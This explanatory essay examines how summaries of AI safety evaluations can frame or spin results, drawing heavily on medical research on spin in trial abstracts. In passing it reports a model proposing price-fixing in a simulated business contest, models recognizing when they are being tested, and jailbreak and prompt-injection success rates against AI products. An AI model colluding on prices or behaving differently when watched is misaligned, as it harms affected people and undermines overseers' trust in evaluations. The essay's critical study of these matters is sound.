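# Framing and Spin in Summaries of AI Safety Evaluations

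## What is being summarized, and who relies on the summary?

Companies that build large AI models test them for danger and publish the results. These tests, called safety evaluations, measure what harm a model could do or help someone do, or how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. The results can fill hundreds of pages, but many of the people who act on them (directors, regulators, legislators) work from something far shorter, such as a one- or two-page executive summary, a company announcement or a news story.

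Framing is the summary writer's choice of wording, emphasis or comparison in presenting a fact. It can change how readers interpret the fact without making it false. Spin is reporting that makes results look better or worse than the evidence supports, whatever the writer's motive.

### What the tests measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives examples of the main kinds of test. Anthropic, a US developer, released the two versions of one model in June 2026. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks those filters, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it.

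Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do if someone misused it. In one, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on virology questions that include images, where human experts average 0.221. Behavioural tests measure what a model does of its own accord while it pursues an ordinary goal. Andon Labs, an outside testing company, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against two other models, with the instruction that only the most profitable would keep operating. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, which it described in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to jailbreak a model, meaning to get past its refusals and filters. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get Fable 5 to do short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% against Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous best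 model on general release.

These numbers mean little without a comparison to human experts, rival models or a predecessor, and a writer can change how a result looks by choosing a different comparison. When a new model does worse than its predecessor on a test, developers call the result a regression. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a regression in a new version of the model behind ChatGPT. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new version broke the company's safety policy more often than the model it replaced, and the difference was statistically significant.

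### Why the results are often ambiguous

Some samples are tiny because few people can take part. Anthropic's trial on novel chemical weapons compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. The company's strongest warning sign in biology came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Of the six teams, two of the three with generalists outperformed all three with specialists, which suggests that the model made up for missing expertise.

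Statisticians express this kind of doubt with a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, which is wider when the estimate is less precise. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 40 test runs and its successor in 6 of 40. The rates are 5% and 15%, a difference of 10 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 4 points lower to about 25 points higher. The interval includes zero, so the difference is "not statistically significant", but it also includes a rise of 20 points. The test therefore doesn't establish whether the rate changed or stayed the same. With 400 runs of each model and the same two rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 6 to 14 points, and chance would be a less plausible explanation for the difference.

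Developers' own wording is sometimes careful on this point. In its August document, OpenAI writes that a model "performs comparably" to an older one and explains in brackets that this means no statistically significant difference. Anthropic reports that attacks hidden in web pages or files succeeded in 8 of 40 coding scenarios without extra safeguards and in 11 of 40 with them, and adds in a footnote that the difference is "not statistically distinguishable from zero". Summarizing either result as "no change" goes beyond the data. The intervals can also be wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows in simulations that most versions of the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, fall short of their stated reliability even with around 50 data points.

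Models can often tell a test from real use, and a larger sample would not fix this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading the internal activations of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in every model, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, gave Mythos 5 pairs of work sessions, one real and one a synthetic copy. The model told them apart correctly 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A good result may therefore mean that the model behaves well or that it recognized the test.

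It is unsettled how much test recognition matters. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of it in Mythos 5 and saw no dramatic change in behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

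A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, weak tools or too little time. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and no one knows when it is complete. In the introduction to its August document, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities", but a later section describes the evaluations as "a lower bound". Both descriptions can be defended, since a determined user may still get more out of the model than testers do at the highest available setting. An executive summary that included only one of the two phrases would give readers an incomplete picture.

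Relevance to real use is the most open to dispute. OpenAI chooses many of its test conversations because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. After finding the self-harm regression, the company saw no increase in bad responses in live experiments with users, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Anthropic discounts some impressive biology results, reasoning that AI tends to perform worse in real settings than on well-specified tasks. That may well be right, but it is Anthropic's judgement about the test rather than something the test measured.

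*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks developers to state which sources of uncertainty they considered and which they left out. Its list of sources includes variation between graders, which are often AI models. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, goes further, arguing that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and need not disclose that these are decisions.

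### From raw result to news story

A test score has few consequences until someone turns it into a claim about capability or risk. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, traces this step through documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. These claims appear mainly in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. Some developers call it a "model card", though *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, by the same researcher, notes that model cards were first proposed as short documents to accompany trained models. Anthropic also publishes risk reports from time to time, which draw on many evaluations to assess the overall risk from all its models. A system card covers one new model and how it changes that assessment.

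The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. Its executive summary takes up about two of them and covers seven topics. One of these is the alignment assessment, which concerns whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The system card condenses this assessment heavily. The raw results are tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, of which experts read hundreds or thousands. The alignment section reduces these to some 119 pages of charts, scores and discussion. A list of key findings at the start of the section takes up fewer than three pages, and the executive summary covers the assessment in one paragraph of about 125 words.

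Launch posts and news stories are two further layers of summary outside the card. A launch post, the company's announcement of a model's release, may give safety a few lines or a page of its own. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reduces the results to seven numbered points and links to the full card. News stories are the last layer, and safety may not be their main subject. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported the model's price and which subscriptions include it.

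Writers must leave out nearly everything at every stage of summarizing, so the absence of a result from a summary proves little. A summary can also stop matching its source if the source is revised after publication. Anthropic amended its June card two days after release. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on three later dates that September. The first revision expanded the card's account of what the alignment tests cannot establish. Anyone who wrote about Astra on launch day worked from the earlier text.

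### Who acts on these documents

The most immediate reader of an evaluation summary works at the company that developed the model. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the material then goes to an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on what the model's abilities mean for the company's risk assessment. That decision includes a threshold determination, which is a developer's judgement of whether a model has reached a capability level that calls for stronger safeguards.

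Some determinations appear to follow almost directly from test scores. OpenAI ran four tests of whether its two updated models could give novices meaningful help towards known biological threats. Each model exceeded the company's indicative level on three of the four, and OpenAI continued to treat both as "High" capability, the level that triggers a dedicated set of safeguards. Other determinations plainly require judgement. Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 could stand in for the world-class specialists a team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. It weighed the six-team exercise and the opinions of expert testers against the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic sense, and concluded that the model was below the threshold but close to it. It then added new filters on advanced biology to Fable 5 anyway. A summary that gave only the verdict, "below the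 threshold", would be accurate but would omit how close the decision was.

Governments also act on the matters these documents cover. Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), three days after publishing the card. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Five pages of the card cover resistance to jailbreaks in cybersecurity, but the timing does not show that any official relied on those pages. The restrictions were easing within weeks. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

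Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand developers' documentation, run its own evaluations and require changes. British legislators are also readers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) devotes sections to the independent verification of safety claims and to the evidence that developers should produce before release. Company boards are further removed from the tests than the executives who report to them. A director who must approve a launch or a safety policy will depend on a condensed version, because 319 pages are too many to go through in a board meeting.

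### Telling spin from its neighbours

The automated attacker discussed earlier completed 5% of its hacking tasks against Fable 5, down from 57% with the previous public model. A writer could report that drop, or report that one task in twenty still succeeds. Both statements are true and differ only in framing, but calling the safeguards unbreakable on this evidence would be spin.

Spin can also make results sound more alarming. The UK AI Security Institute's testers found a jailbreak within a few hours that drew answers to single questions about hacking. About two days later they had extended it to some multi-step attacks, but when Fable 5 was released they could not yet reliably extract complete, long ones. A summary such as "Safeguards broken within hours" omits both the extra time needed for multi-step attacks and the testers' limited success with them.

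Spin differs from lying because it requires neither a false statement nor an intent to mislead. A two-page summary has to leave some results out, and the selection is fair if a reader who later saw the missing results would keep roughly the same view. Honest errors are also distinct from spin. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding that it had configured the test wrongly. A wrong number can mislead as badly as spin, but it is easier to correct because a spun sentence may contain nothing false.

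Defining spin by the text also makes it countable. Two people can each compare a summary with the results behind it and check whether they agree about the mismatch, without guessing what the writer intended. Medical researchers have done this with the abstracts of clinical trials.

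## What has medicine learned about spin in abstracts?

A clinical trial report opens with an abstract, a short summary that many doctors read instead of the full article. Most trials measure several things, so the researchers name one beforehand as the primary outcome, the main test of whether the treatment works. Sometimes patients on the new treatment do no better on that outcome than chance could explain. If the abstract still leads readers to believe the treatment helped, it contains spin. Medical researchers have been counting such abstracts systematically since 2010.

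### The first count

Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, examined 616 reports from December 2006 of randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. The team kept the 72 reports of trials that compared separate groups of patients, clearly identified a primary outcome and found no statistically significant difference on it. "Not significant" meant a p-value of 0.05 or more, which means that if the treatment did nothing, at least 5% of such trials would show a difference as large as the observed one or larger.

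The team defined spin as reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that present the treatment as beneficial despite a nonsignificant primary outcome or distract readers from that result. Two readers appraised each article using a standard form the team had developed in a pilot test.

Later studies reused the scheme, including *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019), which describes three main strategies. Authors may focus on a different result that was significant, such as a secondary outcome, one subgroup of patients or an improvement over time within the treated group. (Patients often improve without treatment, so an improvement over time is weak evidence that the drug works.) They may treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well, or that a new one is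 harmless. Or they may stress the treatment's benefit, with or without admitting that the primary outcome showed none.

Boutron and colleagues found spin in every part of the articles:

| Part of the article | Reports with spin, out of 72 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 13 | 18% | 10% to 29% |
| Abstract, results | 27 | 38% | 26% to 50% |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 | 58% | 46% to 70% |
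| Main text, results | 21 | 29% | 19% to 41% |
| Main text, discussion | 31 | 43% | 31% to 55% |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 | 50% | 38% to 62% |

*“Spin” in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) reports spin in 49 of 72 abstracts (68%) and 44 of the main texts (61%). With only 72 articles, chance could account for this difference. Spin was more common where authors interpreted their numbers than where they reported them. In 17 of the abstracts, the conclusions focused only on the treatment's effectiveness.

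The scheme also grades the level of spin in each conclusion. The level is "high" if the conclusion doesn't acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome, expresses no uncertainty and doesn't recommend further trials. A third of the abstracts had conclusions with high spin.

### A classification of spin

Boutron also worked on a broader classification, which Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) published in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses was developed*. A systematic review gathers all the trials on a question, and a meta-analysis pools their results. The team searched the literature for ways such reviews can mislead and, after discussion, settled on 39 types of spin, 26 of which can also occur in other kinds of study.

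The types fall into three categories, which an invented trial can illustrate. In it, 120 people over 60 with arthritis either wear a new knee brace or receive usual care, and the primary outcome, pain after 12 weeks, doesn't differ significantly between the groups.

Misleading reporting leaves out or underplays information that readers need. The abstract might include the finding that brace wearers slept better but omit the result on pain.

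Misleading interpretation means drawing the wrong conclusion from results that the paper does report. Suppose 9 of the 60 people who wore the brace fell during the trial, compared with 5 of the 60 who didn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the abstract calls the brace safe. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 percentage points fewer falls to about 18 points more, so the brace may still be dangerous.

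Inappropriate extrapolation means applying a result to people, treatments or outcomes that the study did not cover. An abstract would do this if it recommended the brace to young athletes.

Yavchitz and colleagues cite a real case that resembles the falls example. A review of albumin, a fluid given to seriously ill patients, concluded that "albumin is a safe treatment". Patients who received it died 1.11 times as often as the others, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.28. Among patients with burns, the ratio was 1.76 and the interval ran from 0.91 to 2.78, so the data could not rule out a death rate nearly three times as high.

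The team then asked members of Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, to rank the 21 types of spin that can occur in an abstract by how likely they are to distort a reader's interpretation. The 122 participants put unsupported recommendations for medical practice first, misleading titles second and selective reporting of benefits third. Claims of safety based on a nonsignificant result with a wide confidence interval came fourth. The ranking reflects the expert opinion of the 26% of invited members who took part. Testing whether spin changes what readers conclude requires experiments on readers.

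### How prevalence varies

Later audits have applied the 2010 method, or a similar one, to individual specialties. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) screened 1,248 articles from leading journals and found 66 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome, 35 of which (53%) had spin in the title or abstract. The most common form of spin was claiming a benefit based on a significant secondary outcome.

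In cardiology, Khan and colleagues found spin in 53 of 93 abstracts (57%), but only five had a high level of spin in their conclusions. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts (78%). *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, an audit of research on a blood cancer, found it in 25 of 71 trials (35%). In *Do infographics ‘spin’ the findings of health and medical research?*, Muller, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) examined 119 trials from many specialties for which the journal had also published a graphic summary. They found spin in 26% of the abstracts and 33% of the graphics, a difference that chance could explain.

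These percentages are easy to misquote because most of the samples include only trials with a nonsignificant result. Khan and colleagues found 229 cardiology trials with a clear primary outcome and excluded the 136 that had succeeded. The 53 abstracts with spin are 57% of the remaining 93 trials but 23% of all 229, and nobody checked the successful trials for other kinds of spin, such as exaggerating a small benefit. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017) found a similar contrast when they reviewed 35 studies of spin in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*. The median rate in abstracts was about 60% across five counts of trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, and about 16% across two counts that did not select trials this way.

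How much spin an audit finds depends on its checklist as well as the specialty. *Spin and reporting bias in the use of platelet-rich plasma* checked 79 reviews of a treatment for arthritic knees against a long list of types of spin and found at least one type in every review. The list included hiding or not presenting conflicts of interest, which a stricter coder might not call spin. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* looked only for the most severe types and found spin in nearly 8% of reviews. Reviews of nerve damage may well be more careful than reviews of knee treatments, but the different lists probably explain much of the gap between 8% and 100%.

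### Does industry money predict spin?

There is direct evidence that companies sometimes spin results on purpose. Chiu and colleagues describe a study of internal documents about gabapentin, a drug that Pfizer sold. One email had the subject line "spinning Serpell", a reference to a trial's lead investigator. Its sender asked how to make an unflattering comparison "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

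Counts across many trials show much less clearly whether industry funding is linked to spin. Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found spin 1.08 times as common in industry-funded studies as in the rest, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.34. In the body of their article, they conclude that industry studies "were no more likely to have spin", but in the abstract they call the evidence on funding "inconclusive". The abstract is more accurate, because the interval includes a rate one-third higher. Yavchitz and colleagues list reading such a result as proof of no difference as a form of spin.

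Individual audits have produced different results on whether spin is more common in industry-funded trials. Hamdan and colleagues found spin in 13 of 27 industry-funded trials and 16 of 30 publicly funded ones. They note that their earlier audit of anaesthesiology found more spin in industry-sponsored trials. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Muller and colleagues found a significant association between funding source and spin. In wound care, Lockyer and colleagues found spin in the conclusions of 8 of 9 abstracts from for-profit trials and 6 of 10 from not-for-profit trials, but judged the sample too small for a statistical test.

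Poor disclosure could hide a real link between financial interests and spin. Khan and colleagues cite evidence that researchers underreport their financial interests, and in one group of 43 wound care trials, 20 reports didn't name the funder. The audits still show that spin is common without commercial money. Khan and colleagues speculate that academics have their own reason to emphasize positive results, because publishing in a prominent journal helps their careers. For AI, this is a reason to check summaries by academics, government institutes and campaign groups in the same way as those by developers.

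### Why coders can measure it

To judge whether a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, a coder needs to know the trial's primary outcome, the result the researchers had chosen to decide the matter. For many trials, researchers enter it in a public register before recruiting patients, so they can't later promote a more flattering result without leaving a trace. Hamdan and colleagues checked the primary outcome of all 66 trials against the register. Khan and colleagues excluded trials without a clear primary outcome, explaining that they could not have identified spin in them. Reporting guidelines for trials give coders another standard to compare against. *A Brief Overview of Spin* (metaresearch.nl, 2025) offers this as a partial explanation for why researchers study spin mostly in trials and reviews.

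The standard is less firm in practice. In 28 of 51 cases, the dentistry coders had to infer the primary outcome from the calculation of how many patients the trial needed. That is reasonable, since researchers normally size a trial around its main question, but the calculation isn't a public commitment to that outcome.

A sceptic can object that "spin" remains a subjective label even when the primary outcome is known, because one reader may see spin where another sees reasonable emphasis. Some coding rules are open to this objection. Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, examined 423 studies of medical AI tools and treated qualifiers such as "might" and "very" as a way to suggest stronger findings than the data warranted, though many readers would take "might" as a sign of caution. A single reviewer coded most of the studies.

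The usual reply is to have two people code the same articles independently and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters the coders, because two people guessing at random would agree about half the time on a yes-or-no question. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Hamdan and colleagues report 0.67. For different sections of the articles, Lockyer and colleagues report values from 0.62 to 0.76, and Khan and colleagues from 0.64 to 0.79. If each allergy coder flagged about half of the 66 abstracts, a kappa of 0.67 means that they agreed on roughly 84% of them and disagreed on about 11. They settled disagreements by discussion. This level of agreement is good enough to estimate how common spin is in a field,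 but it leaves doubt about any single borderline abstract.

High agreement also doesn't show that the rule is right. Two coders who both count every "might" as spin will agree perfectly and may both be wrong. Vague rules are a related problem. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* tested its criteria on five studies and dropped one criterion that could not be applied objectively. Few teams guard against the coders' own expectations. In the review by Chiu and colleagues, only two of the 34 reports that assessed published articles hid the author, funder or journal from the coders.

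### What carries over to AI evaluations

Treatment trials mostly look for benefit, so a finding of no significant difference disappoints the researchers. AI safety evaluations mostly look for harm, so a finding of no significant rise in misbehaviour is good news for the developer. A summary that changes "no significant increase" to "no increase" repeats the error of the albumin review. An audit of AI summaries would therefore have to check whether writers made claims of safety that nonsignificant results can't support, and whether they buried significant regressions.

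Medicine has studied spin about harm less than spin about benefits, as Qureshi, Naaman and colleagues (2024) note in *Development and Evaluation of a Framework for Identifying and Addressing Spin*. They identified 12 types of spin about harm and searched for them in 100 systematic reviews. Of the 58 reviews that had assessed harm, 28 contained at least one type, as did 6 of the 42 that had not. The most common type extended conclusions about harm to populations, treatments, outcomes or settings that the review had not examined. A summary of an AI evaluation does the same if it turns "the model behaved well in our tests" into "the model behaves well".

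Abstracts can also spin harm with a reassuring adjective. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) quotes an abstract that said an overnight switch between two drugs "was well tolerated". Of the 116 patients, 45 had adverse events and 13 stopped treatment because of them.

Coders of AI summaries would need to check for spin that makes results look worse as well as spin that makes them look better. Yavchitz and colleagues deliberately left out spin that makes a treatment look worse than the evidence supports, because earlier studies had not considered it. *Reverse spin bias* (2026) describes this pattern in reviews of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking. Many review authors reported favourable findings but then declined to recommend the treatment or advised against it. In AI capability tests, whether a result looks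 good depends on the reader. A high virology score is a selling point to a research customer but a warning to a regulator, so a coder must decide what a result means for safety before judging whether the summary overstates or understates it.

The lack of a registered primary outcome is a harder problem, and the wound care audit is the closest medical parallel. Lockyer and colleagues studied 28 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome and 43 that had not clearly specified a primary outcome. The latter reported a median of nine outcomes in the main text and three in the abstract, and 37 of their abstracts claimed a favourable effect. About 74% of their main texts included at least one nonsignificant result, but only 28% of their abstracts did.

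The selection is clearest in the 26 trials whose main text contained both significant and nonsignificant results. Ten of their abstracts gave only significant results, two gave only nonsignificant ones, six gave both, and eight didn't mention significance. Lockyer and colleagues could not say that any single abstract had hidden the trial's main result, because no result was designated as the main one. They could still show that the abstracts as a group favoured good news. The same approach would work on a collection of system cards, but it would support weaker conclusions about any one card.

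Selection is even easier when there are many results. Suppose a developer compares two equally safe models on 40 independent tests, using the usual 5% significance level. About two tests will show a "significant" difference by chance, and the probability of at least one is 87%. With this many tests, a writer can put a lucky improvement in the summary or dismiss a real regression as chance. Naming a primary outcome in advance prevents both by settling which result counts most.

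Some AI evaluations have a partial substitute. OpenAI judges its biology tests against indicative levels, and a coder could check whether a summary reports every test on which a model exceeded them. This works only if the company sets the levels before it sees the scores.

Another option is to compare the summary with the body of the same document, which requires no primary outcome. Chiu and colleagues describe an audit of lung cancer trials in which 9.7% of abstracts were inconsistent with the body of the paper, the lowest rate in their review. This comparison misses any spin that the summary and the body share. For trials, a public register records what the researchers planned, but the developer of a system card writes both the body and the summary and chooses which tests go into each.

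## Does the wording of a summary change what readers conclude?

To test whether spin misleads readers, researchers randomly assign people to read a version of a summary with or without spin, then compare what the two groups conclude. Chiu and colleagues' 2017 review of research on spin covered 35 reports, only two of which had looked at its effect on readers. Experiments since then have had mixed results.

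### The SPIIN trial

Isabelle Boutron led the first randomized experiment on the effects of spin in abstracts, the SPIIN trial (2014). Her team chose 30 abstracts with spin, all from cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on any primary outcome. The team rewrote each abstract without the spin, kept it within 25 words of the original length, and replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A".

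*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints one of these pairs of abstracts, about a breast cancer drug. The disease progressed at 0.92 times the rate with the comparison drug, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The original abstract calls the drug "at least as effective", and the rewritten abstract calls it "not more effective". Both abstracts give the interval, which is compatible with a sizeable benefit or a slight disadvantage, so both conclusions are too firm. In this pair, at least, the trial compared optimistic wording with somewhat pessimistic wording, and the pessimism may account for part of the difference between the groups of readers.

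The readers were 300 clinicians who had run trials, published them or reviewed grant applications. They did not know what the experiment was testing. Each read one abstract and answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The main question was whether the treatment would benefit patients. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average scores:

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference | p-value |
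|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 | 0.03 |
| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| How important was the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 | 0.029 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64 | 0.061 |

The confidence interval for perceived benefit ran from 0.07 to 1.35 points, so the true effect could be close to nothing or almost twice the estimate. Shinohara (2017) puts the effect at 0.24 standard deviations, which is small by convention. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random reader of a spun abstract would give a higher rating than a random reader of an unspun one about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Both groups' average ratings were well below the middle of the scale. Such spin would rarely convince a sceptical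 expert, though it could change the outcome of a close decision.

The lower scores for rigour suggest that some clinicians sensed a problem with the spun abstracts, but as a group they still rated the treatment higher. They were also more interested in reading the full article, which might have corrected their impression, but the trial did not measure whether anyone would read it.

### Later trials with clinicians and students

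Shinohara's experiment varied only the conclusion of the abstract. Each of 567 Japanese primary care doctors read one of five psychiatry abstracts, with either its original overstated conclusion or a plain one. In both versions, the methods and results sections named the primary outcomes and gave their figures. The overstatement had no detectable effect on perceived benefit. Doctors who read the overstated conclusion rated the treatment's benefit at 4.10 out of 10, compared with 4.18 for those who read the plain one, and the confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about 0.3 points. Doctors also rated the overstated conclusions almost a full point lower for validity.

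One likely reason is that the doctors could check the conclusion against the results. More than 60% said they relied mainly on the results section, and only about 15% on the conclusion. The overstatements were also mild. Two of the five "overstated" conclusions included the fact that the treatment had not improved the main symptoms. Only 11% of invited doctors visited the study's website, and they may have been unusually keen readers of research. Even so, this is good evidence that a flattering conclusion misleads trained readers less when the main result is stated clearly beside it.

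*The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts of randomized controlled* (2026) is closer to SPIIN in design. It is an experiment with 190 clinicians and researchers who read about behavioural treatments for depression. Those who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.53 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 1.07. The paper concludes that spin did not convincingly affect readers, but that there was no convincing support for a null effect either. Its estimate is close to SPIIN's and the intervals overlap almost entirely, even though the two papers' conclusions appear to conflict. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a rise of about 0.6 points and an interval from 0.2 to 1.0. This rough calculation makes a small effect on experts more plausible than none when there is spin throughout the abstract.

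Promotional phrases may have little effect by themselves. In *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, Millar and Budgell added six such phrases, including "convincing evidence", to abstracts on spinal care and found no significant change in readers' ratings. The interim results come from 36 chiropractic students, too few to show whether the phrases have a small effect.

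Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) found by far the largest effect among medically trained readers, in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*. They invented a trial of two drugs for back pain, Naranex and Bulofil, in which the difference between the drugs was not statistically significant. They then asked 297 people, 81% of them students, how strongly they agreed on a scale from 1 to 7 that Naranex was better. The median answer was 1 among those who read the plain abstract and 6 among those who read the spun one. The spin was heavy, affecting the title, results and conclusions, and the spun version included favourable results for subgroups of patients that the plain version left out. The experiment used only one invented abstract, so it can't show how far the result generalizes.

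The same experiment also varied the statistics. Naranex's advantage was always 1.31 points on a 24-point disability scale, but the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 2.70 in one version and from 0.08 to 2.54 in another. This small difference makes only the second result statistically significant. Among people who read abstracts without spin, the median answer was 1 for the first version and 7 for the second. Many readers apparently took "no statistically significant difference" as a reason to reject the claim that Naranex was better, although the data weakly favoured it. Removing spin therefore doesn't guarantee that people will read an uncertain result correctly.

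### Patients, and what expertise changes

Spin in news stories affects lay readers more than spin in abstracts affects experts. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, recruited 900 people, mostly patients, from an online health community. Each read one news story about a drug, either as published or with the spin removed, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to benefit patients. Spin raised the average rating from 5.8 to 7.5 for laboratory and animal studies, from 5.8 to 7.6 for early trials without random assignment, and from 4.9 to 7.2 for later randomized trials. These effects are about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations, at least about three times the size of the effect in SPIIN.

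The materials explain part of the difference. Where a study had several spun news stories, the team picked the one with the most spin. They also added warnings to the rewritten versions, such as that fewer than 10% of drugs tested in preliminary clinical studies are approved. The experiments therefore measured the combined effect of removing spin and adding warnings. Boutron and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' experience and the figures in an abstract could also explain why SPIIN's effect was smaller.

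*Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) used the data on the Japanese doctors to examine which of them had marked the overstated conclusions down. Of those who had led clinical research, 67% rated the overstated conclusion below 5 out of 10 for validity, compared with 49% of the rest. But the experienced researchers were also harsher on abstracts that contained no overstatement, so they may have been more suspicious in general rather than better at telling good conclusions from bad ones. Doctors who had graduated longer ago were less likely to mark down an overstatement, and attending a workshop on evaluating evidence made no detectable difference.

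### When only the wording differs

Spin usually changes which facts a summary includes as well as how it presents them. Psychologists have isolated the effect of wording by describing identical facts in two ways. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would probably kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight it. They told one group that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first. They told another group that 400 would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first, although the outcomes were the same.

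Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) ran a similar experiment in which people chose between radiation and surgery, which has a higher immediate risk of death, as treatments for lung cancer. Of the participants who saw survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw the figures as deaths. The effect was no smaller among doctors than among patients.

The disease experiment has held up well. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated it with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original size. Researchers still disagree about what the effect means. David Mandel (2014) found that it vanished when the options specified that "exactly" 200 people would be saved or "exactly" 400 would die. Many people had apparently taken "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes their choice a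 reasonable response to an ambiguous sentence.

Writers can also frame a result by reporting it in relative or absolute terms. If a safeguard lowers the rate of successful attacks from 2% to 1%, a writer can say that it halves the rate or that it lowers the rate by one percentage point. Elie Akl and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 studies of how health professionals and the public respond to different statistical formats. People perceived relative reductions as larger than the equivalent absolute ones and found them more persuasive. *Do clinicians understand the size of treatment effects*, a survey of 531 clinicians in eight countries, found that they understood absolute differences best and relative risks next best, but understood no format well.

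Framing that changes people's judgements doesn't always change their behaviour. In a companion review of positively and negatively framed health messages, Akl and colleagues found little if any consistent effect on what people did.

### The Columbia slide

Experiments like these last a few minutes and have no consequences for the reader. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows what can happen when managers depend on a summary in a real emergency. During the launch in January 2003, insulating foam struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed the damage and presented their findings on slides to colleagues, one of whom gave senior managers a brief oral summary. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

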